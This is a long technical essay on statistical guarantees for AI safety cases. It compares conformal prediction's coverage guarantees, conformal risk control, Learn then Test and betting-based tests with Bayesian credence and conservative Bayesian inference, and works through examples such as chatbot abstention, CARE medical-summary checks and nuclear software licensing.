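Suppose the classifier gives a message 28%, 26%, 20%, 16% and 10% for the five categories. None reaches 30%, so the prediction set is empty and certain to be wrong, while a set of all five categories would be certain to be right. Shafer and Vovk use cases like these to show that the confidence level can't serve as betting odds once the set is known. Even supporters of the method can forget this. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient whose prediction set at 95% confidence is {B, D}, and say this means that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". That is a credence about one patient, which the guarantee doesn't provide.

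The 90% is the share of repetitions in which the set contains the true answer, where each repetition means drawing 99 calibration cases, computing a threshold and building the set for a new case. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes it as a fraction over inputs, outputs and calibration sets together. It is therefore also an average over easy and hard kinds of message.

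A company will usually calibrate once, then use the same threshold for thousands of messages. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in images of the colon, then calibrated it many times, using calibration sets of different sizes and a target of 90%. Averaged over the calibrations, coverage was above 90%, as the theory guarantees. But with only 10 images in the calibration set, 19% of calibrations gave coverage below 85%. These shortfalls disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

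Theory predicts this spread if the cases are independent draws from one distribution (a stronger assumption than exchangeability) and the scores are continuous, so ties don't occur. If we replace each score with the share of all possible cases that score no higher, these shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The coverage that a calibration set produces is the share at its threshold. For the company's classifier, that is the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is 0.90 × 0.10 / 101, so its standard deviation is about 0.03.

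The experiment with 10 images fits this theory. The threshold there is the largest of ten scores, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten random numbers are below 0.85. The probability of this is 0.85^10, or about 20%, and the observed rate was 19%.

The table gives the spread for three sizes of calibration set, each with an average coverage of exactly 90%.

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 85% | Coverage reached by 95% of calibration sets |
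|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 23% | 71.7% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 6% | 84.7% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | under 0.001% | 88.4% |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With 99, the company has a 46% chance of getting a threshold whose coverage is below 90%. It can reduce that chance to 2.5% by using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, but this makes the sets larger. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of bound in predicting the states a physical system can reach, with one number for the coverage and another for the confidence that a single calibration achieves it.

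Full conformal prediction has no such protection in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a perverse score function that, with a 90% target and a large amount of data, gives zero coverage for nearly 10% of data sets. Average coverage can still be 90% because coverage is higher for the other data sets.

Another remedy is to keep adding data. In the setting that Shafer and Vovk prefer, the true answer arrives after each prediction and joins the data for the next one. They show that the errors are then independent, so over time a single system's share of correct predictions settles at the confidence level. This works only if somebody supplies the true answers promptly. Kladny and colleagues consider frequent recalibration on fresh data infeasible in clinics, and it may also be difficult for a company whose staff have to label chatbot messages by hand.

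An outsider with enough labelled messages can check whether the company has implemented the method properly. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend repeating the procedure many times. In 100 trials, each with 99 fresh calibration cases and 1,000 fresh test cases, the average coverage should be 90%. The standard deviation of that average is about 0.3 percentage points, so an average of 88% would point to a mistake. When fresh data are scarce, they recommend randomly splitting one data set repeatedly. Random splitting makes the cases exchangeable, so this check can expose faulty code but can't show whether next month's messages will resemble the data set.

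### The link to binomial bounds

The 84.7% in the table is equivalent to a Clopper–Pearson bound. Coverage falls below 84.7% only if at most 9 of the 99 calibration scores lie in the top 15.3% of the distribution, which has a 5% chance of happening. For a test with 9 failures in 99 trials, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 15.3% on the failure rate.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, notes that the two guarantees are very similar. In a binomial test, the tester decides what counts as a failure and then counts the failures, whereas in conformal prediction the tester decides how many scores will lie above the threshold, 9 in this case, and the data determine the threshold.

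Suppose a grader gives each answer to the 520 prompts a harmfulness score on a continuous scale, and the tester takes the highest score as the threshold. With 95% confidence, at most 0.57% of future answers will score higher, the same bound as after a clean test. The probability that the next answer scores higher is 1 in 521. A uniform prior gave almost the same figure, 1 in 522, for the chance that the next prompt produces a harmful output. The 1 in 521 needs no prior, but it is an average over all the sets of 520 scores the tester might have drawn, whereas the 1 in 522 is a credence based on the results the tester actually got.

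### How safety papers have misread the guarantee

The formulas are so alike that it is easy to use one guarantee where the other belongs. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this mistake appears in three 2024 papers on the safety of autonomous and neural-network-controlled systems. The goal in those papers was to bound the probability that a system would reach an unsafe state. According to Coppola and Mazo, the papers' method amounts to scoring each test run 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe, then treating Vovk's result about prediction sets as a confidence bound on the rate of unsafe runs.

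Coppola and Mazo explain the problem using two test runs, but it also occurs with 99 runs and a threshold at the 90th smallest score. If at most 9 runs are unsafe, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set for the next run is {safe}. If 10 or more are unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the set is {safe, unsafe}, which is always correct but uninformative.

Now suppose that the true rate of unsafe runs is 20%. In 99.7% of calibrations, at least 10 of the 99 runs are unsafe, so the set includes both outcomes and has 100% coverage. In the other 0.3%, the set is {safe} and has 80% coverage. Vovk's guarantee that at least 95% of calibrations reach 84.7% coverage holds easily, but it holds because the set nearly always includes both outcomes, which makes it useless. The guarantee doesn't imply that at most 15.3% of runs are unsafe, and with a true rate of 20%, that conclusion is false whatever the calibration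 result.

Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson for this purpose. These can also miss the true rate after an unlucky test, but they change with the number of unsafe runs. After 20 unsafe runs in 99, for example, the 95% upper bound is about 28%, whereas the prediction set is {safe, unsafe} for any count of 10 or more.

They also criticise one of the three papers for letting its error level depend on the calibration data, because Vovk's theorem requires the user to choose the level beforehand. I think this mistake can be less damaging than it sounds, because putting the observed number of failures into Vovk's formula gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid if the runs are independent. The figure is then right, but the cited theorem doesn't establish it. That still matters in a safety case, since reviewers need to check the argument as well as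 the number.

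## The case for coverage: controlling a model's error rate

Prediction sets work well when the possible answers form a short list, like the five categories of chatbot message, but nobody can list every answer a language model might give to a medical question. A safety case also usually needs a limit on how often the model is wrong, which a prediction set doesn't directly provide. Risk control methods keep the model's single answer and use a threshold to decide whether to act on it. The system might withhold a doubtful answer, delete doubtful claims or send them to a person for review. Calibration sets the threshold so that the remaining errors stay below a target.

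### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended conformal prediction from coverage to losses. A loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad the result is for one case, such as the share of a tumour that an image model fails to mark. The main condition is that the loss for each case never increases as the threshold gets stricter.

Suppose a chatbot gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 1. It shows the answer if the score is at least λ and otherwise tells the user that it doesn't know. The loss is 1 if the user sees a wrong answer and 0 if the answer is right or withheld. Raising λ never reveals an answer that was withheld before, so it never increases the loss.

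With n calibration cases, losses between 0 and 1 and a target of α, conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

Suppose the company has 199 labelled questions and wants users to see a wrong answer to at most 5% of questions. The total calibration loss, which here is the number of wrong answers the chatbot gives to the labelled questions, can be at most 9, because (9 + 1)/200 = 0.05. If the chatbot gives 10 wrong answers at a threshold of 0.71 and 9 at 0.72, the company uses 0.72.

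Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target, the rule allows 9 misses, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score, as before.

The proof also resembles the earlier one. If the company knew the loss on the next question too, it could pick the lowest threshold at which the average of all 200 losses was at most 5%. That threshold would depend on the set of 200 questions but not on their order. Since the next question is equally likely to be any of the 200, its expected loss at that threshold would be at most 5%. The company doesn't know the next loss, so it uses the "+ 1" to count that loss as the largest possible. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

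As with prediction sets, the "+ 1" limits how low the target can be. Even if the calibration losses are all zero, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so the method can't certify a target below that. With 199 cases, the limit is 0.5%. If the company asked for 0.1%, no threshold would qualify, and the method would fall back on the strictest setting, at which the chatbot answers nothing. A target of one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, would require at least 9,999,999 calibration cases, even if none had any loss.

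When the largest possible loss is B instead of 1, the rule adds B. This matters if some errors are much worse than others. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the example of a brain scan, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal result has a loss of 0.1. On that scale, a target average loss of 0.5 requires at least 199 calibration cases, because 100/(199 + 1) = 0.5. A larger B requires more calibration data, even if no calibration case has a loss that large.

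The rule usually leaves some of the permitted risk unused. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) tested it on an image classification task with 50 calibration cases and a target of 15%, and the average loss was 14.21%. Their improved version, which reallocates the unused risk, had an average loss of 14.95%. It kept the same guarantee and reduced the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

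### Losses that can rise

Users may care more about the error rate among the answers they see, but that rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If 1 of 10 answers shown is wrong and a stricter threshold withholds two of the right ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the ordinary rule can allow an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. This is because a search through enough thresholds may find one that did well on the calibration cases by luck. They suggest replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee, but it's only efficient if the loss rarely rises.

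Later work relaxes the requirement that the loss never rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. First, a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that no single case affects it too much. Second, stability is enough to control the risk. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves guarantees for losses that can rise, as long as the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds.

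### An average over calibrations or a limit on one threshold

The expected loss, like the coverage of prediction sets, is averaged over both calibration sets and new cases, so the threshold chosen from a particular calibration set can have a true error rate above the target.

Bates and colleagues offer a different guarantee with their risk-controlling prediction sets. The user chooses a target risk α and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold has a true risk of at most α. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, then picks the lowest threshold for which that bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is below α. The calibration cases must be independent draws from one distribution.

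When the loss is 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound, which is again the Clopper–Pearson bound. Four wrong answers in 199 give a 95% upper bound of about 4.5%, and five give about 5.2%. The company may therefore allow only four wrong answers, whereas conformal risk control allowed nine.

The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% target. It assumes that the chatbot would be wrong far more than 5% of the time if it answered every question, and that no two confidence scores are equal.

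| | Expected loss at most 5% | True error rate at most 5%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers allowed in 199 | 9 | 4 |
| Chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate above 5% | 46% | 2.7% |
| True error rate, averaged over calibrations | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Fewest calibration cases that can meet the target | 19 | 59 |

The high-probability guarantee makes a bad threshold much less likely, but it requires withholding more answers. It also doesn't limit how high the error rate can be when the threshold is bad. If 95% of thresholds had an error rate of exactly 5% and the rest had an error rate of 100%, the average error rate would be 9.75%.

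The high-probability guarantee is usually better for a developer that calibrates once and then answers millions of questions, because the same threshold applies to all of them. The expected-loss guarantee makes more sense when there are many separate calibrations, such as one for each customer, and the average across them matters. A safety case should specify which guarantee it uses, since "at most 5%" could refer to either.

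The guarantees of different risk-control methods are easy to confuse, and a reader who relies on a method's name may expect the wrong one. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes conformal risk control as a method that keeps the error rate among given answers below a target "with high probability". The original method bounds an average and counts withheld answers as harmless, so it neither controls the error rate among given answers nor provides a high-probability guarantee. Kotte's experiments do have a high-probability guarantee, but it comes from a different method, Learn then Test.

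Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to averaging over calibration sets that nobody observed. They show that the left-hand side of the conformal risk control rule is also the mean of a Bayesian upper bound on the loss, and propose using the whole distribution of that bound. With nine wrong answers in 199, the distribution gives a 54% probability that the error rate is at most 5%. Requiring a 95% probability would again limit the company to four wrong answers.

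Snell and Griffiths present this as a bound that holds for any prior. That seems too strong if "prior" covers every belief a person might start with, because someone who was already certain that the error rate was 10% would still be certain after seeing the calibration results.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a high-probability guarantee that works even when the loss can rise, or when a system has several thresholds to set at once. They treat every candidate setting as a hypothesis to test:

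1. For each setting, assume that its true risk is above the target.
2. Compute a p-value, which bounds the chance of calibration results at least this good if the assumption were true.
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of tests.

In the chatbot example, five wrong answers in 199 have a p-value of 6.4%, and four have a p-value of 2.7%. If the company tested only one setting, it could certify that setting with four wrong answers. But if it tests 20 unsafe settings at the 5% level, it is far too likely to pass one by luck. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by 20. Each setting then needs a p-value of 0.25% or less, which allows at most two wrong answers.

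Fixed-sequence testing is less strict. The company puts the settings in order before it looks at the calibration results, usually from the strictest to the most permissive. It tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. To certify any unsafe setting, it would have to pass the first unsafe setting in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each test can therefore allow four wrong answers again. The company may then choose any certified setting, such as the one where the model answers the most questions. A bad order can stop the tests before they reach a useful setting, but the guarantee still holds.

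The p-value is simple to compute when the loss is 0 or 1. Losses in between require a more general inequality, and a poor choice can greatly increase the number of cases needed. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average loss. With 199 cases and 95% confidence, this is 8.7 percentage points, so the company couldn't certify a 5% target even with no errors. It would need 600 error-free cases, compared with 59 for the exact binomial test. Other inequalities give tighter bounds when the losses vary little from case to case.

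### Tests based on betting

Another way to test a setting is to bet against the hypothesis that it is unsafe. The tester starts with £1 and chooses a stake κ before seeing each case. After the case, the tester's money is multiplied by

1 + κ(α − loss)

With a 5% target and a stake of 0.5, a case without loss multiplies the tester's money by 1.025, and a wrong answer by 0.525. If the true error rate is 5% or more, these bets don't make money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1 in 20. A tester who does reach £20 can certify the setting with 95% confidence.

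At this stake, reaching £20 takes 122 cases without a loss. The largest possible stake requires only 59, as does the exact binomial test, but a single wrong answer at that stake loses everything. Practical methods adjust the stake based on the losses so far.

The money at a stage fixed in advance is an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. As Bai and Ramdas note, e-values, unlike ordinary p-values, remain valid when the tester picks the significance level after seeing the data. The tester can also stop as soon as the money reaches £20, which makes betting useful for monitoring systems in operation.

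### Abstaining from answers

A reasoning model with a limit on its output sometimes has to answer before it has finished working. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses conformal risk control to decide which of these answers to submit. The method scores each answer by how improbable its tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) were when the model generated them, averaged over the least probable 10%. If the score is too high, the system withholds the answer.

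One experiment tested an 8-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, with a target of 6.5% wrong submissions. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, calibration reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%. With twice that limit, it reduced them from 41.8% to 6.5%. On another set of problems, DAPO, the rate at the shorter limit was 7.1%, which is above the target. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to an average over calibrations. A test of 500 problems also has a standard error of about one percentage point.

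These rates count every problem, including those the system didn't answer. At the shorter limit on Omni-MATH, it answered only about 22% of problems, so the 5.8% error rate means roughly 26% of submitted answers were wrong. On a coding benchmark at the longer limit, the system submitted wrong answers to 4.8% of all problems, which amounted to 8.1% of its submissions. Chen and Li explain this distinction clearly, but someone who saw only the rate over all problems could badly overestimate how reliable the system's answers are.

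### Checking claims and medical summaries

Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful claim wastes the rest of it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Mohri and Hashimoto that deletes individual claims below a calibrated confidence threshold. CARE's own method leaves the text unchanged and marks doubtful sentences for a clinician to check. It gives a different guarantee for each of two kinds of error in medical summaries.

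CARE marks sentences in a summary that the patient's records may not support. It uses conformal risk control to bound the chance that a summary contains an unmarked unsupported sentence. The target was 15%, and the average rate ranged from 5.7% to 12.8% across five collections of documents. CARE marked 8% to 24% of the summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Rejecting whole summaries under the same guarantee would have discarded 28% to 84% of them.

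A summary may also leave out something important. CARE marks a sentence in the original records if it seems both important and missing from the summary. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds for these two criteria with Learn then Test, which guarantees with 95% confidence that CARE fails to mark, on average, at most 15% of a document's omissions. This requires at least 19 calibration documents, because 19 is the smallest n for which 0.85^n is below 0.05.

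The average share of omissions without a mark was between 2.0% and 10.4%. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold and then added the other threshold without calibrating it, the share rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, because the second threshold removed marks from omissions that the first had caught. Developers often add a filter to a system after testing it, and this result shows how that can invalidate a bound even if the data haven't changed.

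To meet the target, CARE marked about 26% to 29% of the source sentences in the two collections of short documents, but 62% to 72% in the three collections of long ones. An average share can also sound more reassuring than it should, since CARE left at least one omission unmarked in 56% to 94% of the long documents.

All these rates depend on who decides what counts as an error. Bedi and colleagues calibrated against labels from GPT-5. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations, 6.7% of omissions had no mark according to one and 21.0% according to the other. Fifteen conversations are too few to give a precise rate, but both clinicians judged the same documents, so the difference comes from their views of what was important. The guarantee covers errors as the labels define them. It also holds on average over all documents, not separately for each group of patients.

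In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, clinicians working without CARE highlighted 50.4% of omissions. With CARE, they highlighted 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their highlights and CARE's marks together covered 79.0%.

### Toxic answers and other bad tails

A model can have a low average loss and still give a few very bad answers. If a grader scores toxicity from 0 to 1, an average of 0.02 could mean that every answer scores 0.02, or that one answer in 50 scores 1 and the rest score 0. A developer can instead set the loss to 1 for any answer that scores above a threshold, such as 0.8, and to 0 otherwise. The bound on average loss then limits how often answers exceed that threshold.

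Another option is to bound the average loss over the worst 5% of answers, known as the conditional value at risk. A bound on the overall average already gives a rough limit, because the worst 5% can't average more than 20 times the overall average. If the overall average is 0.02, the worst 5% can average at most 0.4. Estimating the tail directly could give a tighter limit but uses much less of the data, since the worst 5% of 199 answers is about ten answers. *Conformal Risk Control* also extends its method from average losses to quantiles, which can limit the loss that a chosen share of answers stay below.

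### How often a guarantee is available

Kotte tried to certify a range of systems, and most failed certification. The study used six open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six ways of scoring a model's confidence. The datasets covered four tasks: finding names in text, filling in structured records, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Not every score applied to every case, so there were 179 combinations. Kotte tested each at target error rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, for a total of 716 configurations.

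For each configuration, Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and 40% for testing. Kotte then used a fixed-sequence test to look for a threshold at which the error rate among the answers the model gave was below the target, with 90% confidence. Kotte compared three bounds. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation in losses, the empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variation in the data, and the third bound is based on betting.

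| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Certified where losses varied little, of 88 | Certified where losses varied more, of 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| Betting | 80 | 72 | 8 |

Even the best of the three certified only 11% of configurations. No certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data in the main run, and repeating the study with five different data splits produced only one violation for each bound. These tests used data from the same source as the calibration set, and the thresholds mostly failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

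The three bounds make certification look slightly harder than it is. In an appendix, Kotte reports that the usual test for Learn then Test, which combines inequalities by Hoeffding and Bentkus, certified 94 configurations. Over the five splits, 6 of its 479 certificates (1.3%) failed on the test data, while the method allows up to 10%. Kotte left this test out of the main comparison to preserve its record of no violations. But a method that almost never fails when it may fail 10% of the time is probably too cautious, and it leaves some useful configurations uncertified.

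Most certificates were for the structured-record task, where the average loss was 3.3% before any answers were withheld. On the hardest question-answering dataset, the models were wrong 80% of the time, and Kotte could certify nothing even at a 20% target. Loosening the target to 40% helped a little, with the best bound certifying 28% of combinations for finding names, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. A guarantee that at most 40% of answers are wrong could help sort work for human review but would be hard to use in a safety case.

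Much of the difficulty has nothing to do with the choice of bound. Let μ be the average loss if the model answers everything, and let a be the share of answers it withholds. Those it gives may have an average loss of at most α, and those it withholds can have a loss of at most 1, so

μ ≤ α(1 − a) + a

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

When Kotte ran the 72-billion-parameter model on finding names in news articles, its error rate μ was 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, the model must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. For example, if 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the system withholds 15 of the wrong ones, 9 of the remaining 85 are wrong, or 10.6%. Withholding one more wrong answer lowers the rate to 8 in 84, or 9.5%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, with a μ of 0.42, the minimum is 35.6%.

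This floor applies when the 10% target is for the error rate among given answers. If the target were for the error rate across all questions, as in ordinary conformal risk control, withholding 14 of the 24 wrong answers would be enough.

The floor also assumes that the system withholds the worst answers first, so in practice it will usually have to withhold more. The best general score in the study came from asking the model the same question ten times and measuring how often the answers agreed. On the news task, it ranked a better answer above a worse one only about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger model lowers the floor by making fewer errors, and a better score brings the system closer to the floor, but more calibration data can't do either. If the confidence score carries no information about which answers are wrong, the error rate among given answers stays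 at 24% at every threshold, and the system can meet a 10% target only by answering nothing.

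## The case for credence: probability as a judgement about this system

A developer that sets a threshold using a method with 95% confidence knows how often the method goes wrong. But it has to make a single decision about whether to release the model it has built, and supporters of credence argue that only a degree of belief can guide that decision.

### One decision about one system

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth £10 million, and a serious accident would cost £2 billion. The release is worth the risk if the chance of an accident is below 0.5%. A confidence level can't be used in that comparison, because it describes all the tests the developer might have run. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a founding paper of engineering risk analysis, argues that no risk is acceptable in isolation. People accept a risk for the benefits that come with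 it, so an analyst has to express the risk in a form they can weigh against those benefits.

Kaplan and Garrick thought both schools of probability were right, but about different ideas with the same name. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they imagined a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Your confidence that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632 is a probability of 0.632. If you give a horse a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow, you are as confident that it will win as you are that the draw will produce such a number, even though the race happens only once. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a mission to Mars as another example of a one-time event.

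A credence depends on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have said it was very risky. Anthropic was in much the same position as the man when it rated the risk from biological weapons without knowing that its filters were off for contractors.

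A credence can also draw on evidence that a test count leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often a turbine trips at one power plant by forming a prior from engineers' general knowledge and the records of similar plants, then updating it with the plant's own record. Similarly, suppose that an assessor's knowledge of a developer's earlier models is equivalent to seeing two harmful answers in 200 prompts. After 520 clean answers from the new model, the chance that the next answer is harmful is 2/720, or 0.28%. This is higher than the 0.19% under the uniform prior because the assessor has seen similar models fail, and so suspects that the clean test was partly luck.

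Wilson and colleagues report that risk scientists often recommend subjective probabilities for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. They also want assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind each probability is, since 10% looks the same whether it comes from a careful study or a guess.

One obvious objection is that a developer can believe whatever it likes. Kaplan answers that the evidence fixes the probability, and quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two beings with the same total knowledge must assign the same probabilities. This is too strong, because the four priors in the earlier table are all consistent with Bayes' rule but led to very different answers after the same test, and no accepted method picks one of them. A more modest defence is that credences must be coherent, which means that no set of bets the person would accept can guarantee them an overall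 loss. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) adds that coherence together with exchangeability leads to conclusions that look objective, while making clear which assumption each one rests on.

### De Finetti's theorem

Users of conformal prediction usually treat exchangeability as a fact about how cases arise, for example by random sampling from one pool. Bruno de Finetti, who developed the subjective theory of probability in works such as *La prévision* (1937), treated it as a judgement. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) explains the difference with an urn that holds a fixed but unknown mix of two colours. Someone who thinks the order of the draws carries no information has exchangeable credences about them. Those credences express what the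 person knows and need not describe the physical process.

De Finetti's theorem shows what this judgement commits a person to. Suppose that someone's credences about an unlimited sequence of answers, each either harmful or harmless, are exchangeable. Then the person must be certain that the share of harmful answers will settle down to some limit. There is also exactly one probability distribution π over rates from 0 to 1 such that, for any particular sequence of n answers with k harmful ones,

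P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dπ(p)

If the answers are independent and each is harmful with probability p, the chance of the sequence is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The integral averages this chance over all possible rates, weighted by π, the person's credence about the long-run share. So the person's credences match those of someone who believes in a fixed, unknown harm rate and holds π as a prior over it, even if the person has never thought about a rate.

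For example, suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance that the first answer is harmful, and a 20% chance that the second is harmful if the first is. The chance that both are harmful is then 0.2%. In the formula, the average of p is 0.01 and the average of p² is 0.002, so the standard deviation of π is √(0.002 − 0.0001), or about 4.4 percentage points. These two judgements about individual answers fix the mean and the spread of a prior. If the assessor had given every answer a 1% chance, whatever came before, π would have all its weight on 1%, and no test could change it. As Fortini and Petrone note, a person who treats the cases as independent learns nothing from them.

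According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem*, the result fails for finite sequences. The earlier urn with two red balls and three white ones is an example. If two balls are drawn without replacement, the chance that both are red is 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%. Under any prior over a rate p of drawing red, the average of p² is at least the square of the average of p, so the chance of two reds would be at least (2/5)², or 16%. No prior fits this urn, although the draws are exchangeable. Conformal prediction works for finite sequences, so its guarantee can hold where no such prior exists. But a chatbot may answer many millions of prompts, so an unlimited sequence is a reasonable idealisation.

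Supporters of coverage can accept the theorem without holding a prior. They can say that the answers are independent draws at a fixed but unknown rate. Such draws are exchangeable, and the formula then puts all its weight on the true rate, whatever that is. The Clopper–Pearson bound requires no further assumptions. Supporters need a prior only when they go on to say how likely it is that this particular model is safe, which is what the decision-maker wants to know.

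The theorem also leaves the choice of prior open, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates around the observed share as data accumulate, so people with different priors eventually agree, though this can take many more than 520 prompts.

Coherence also does not make a credence accurate. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, separates the probabilities a forecaster reasons with from those that govern what happens. A forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with each other and still differ from the ones that govern outcomes. If the outcomes are exchangeable and the forecasts use the correct probabilities, the forecasts and the observed frequencies converge on the same value. The correctness of those probabilities is an extra assumption that a developer has to defend with evidence about the model.

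### A credence about a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick describe a risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They observe that when an analyst presents such a description, somebody always asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the likelihoods are already degrees of confidence, the question seems to make no sense.

Their solution is to imagine taking the same course of action a great many times and recording how often each accident happens. The resulting frequency, φ, is a fact about the system and its surroundings. Nobody has run this experiment, so the analyst doesn't know φ and expresses that uncertainty as a probability curve over its possible values. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". It has the same two levels as de Finetti's formula, in which p is the frequency and π is the credence about it.

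In this format, "95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000" means

credence(φ < 1/10,000) = 0.95

Read as a credence, 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) means that the assessor would give odds of 19 to 1 that its long-run failure rate on demands from the same source is below that figure. The 1 in 10,000 refers to the system, and the 95% to the assessor's knowledge. Under the coverage reading, the same claim reports the result of a procedure, and a developer would need about 30,000 demands without a failure to make it. An assessor might reach 95% credence with fewer tests if the other evidence is good, or still fall short after 30,000 if it is bad.

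Credences about a system's failure rate carry more information than a single probability that it will fail on the next demand. Suppose one assessor knows that a system fails on 1% of demands, while another is 99% sure that it never fails and 1% sure that it always does. Both give a 1% chance of failure on the next demand. But over the next 100 demands, the first assessor gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, and the second gives 1%. A developer planning a large release would want to know which assessor is right, and the figure for a single demand can't distinguish them.

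The 95% statement gives only one point on the curve, and the remaining 5% could fall on any higher failure rate, as Littlewood and Wright warned. If all of that 5% is on a rate just above 1 in 10,000 and the other 95% is on zero, the chance of failure on the next demand is about 1 in 200,000. If the 5% is instead on certain failure, the chance is about 1 in 20.

Kaplan and Garrick apply the same format to accidents that nobody has thought of, which Anthropic's August report covered with a separate term. They add a category called "other" to the list and estimate its frequency with Bayes' rule. Their evidence is that no accident in this category has ever happened, since any that had happened would already be on the list. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the count would be zero however often surprises occurred. A better measure would be the number of accidents that analysts added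 to the list only after they had happened.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts often can't describe a whole probability curve, but may be willing to state one point on it. Researchers at City, University of London developed a method that uses that point and assumes the worst about the rest of the curve.

Part of their motivation came from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. The original requirement was that its protection software fail on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a second, simpler protection system, and the regulators accepted the lower standard. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield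 and colleagues (2011) recall an argument from that time that because the experts were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, everyone could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when this step is valid. Say an expert has a credence of 1 − x that the failure probability per demand is at most y. The most pessimistic curve that fits this statement puts 1 − x exactly at y and the remaining x on certain failure. The expected failure probability is then

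(1 − x)y + x

Suppose an expert believes that a system's probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000, and assumes that the system is certain to fail if this belief is wrong. The expert would need about 99.91% credence in that bound to conclude that the overall probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000.

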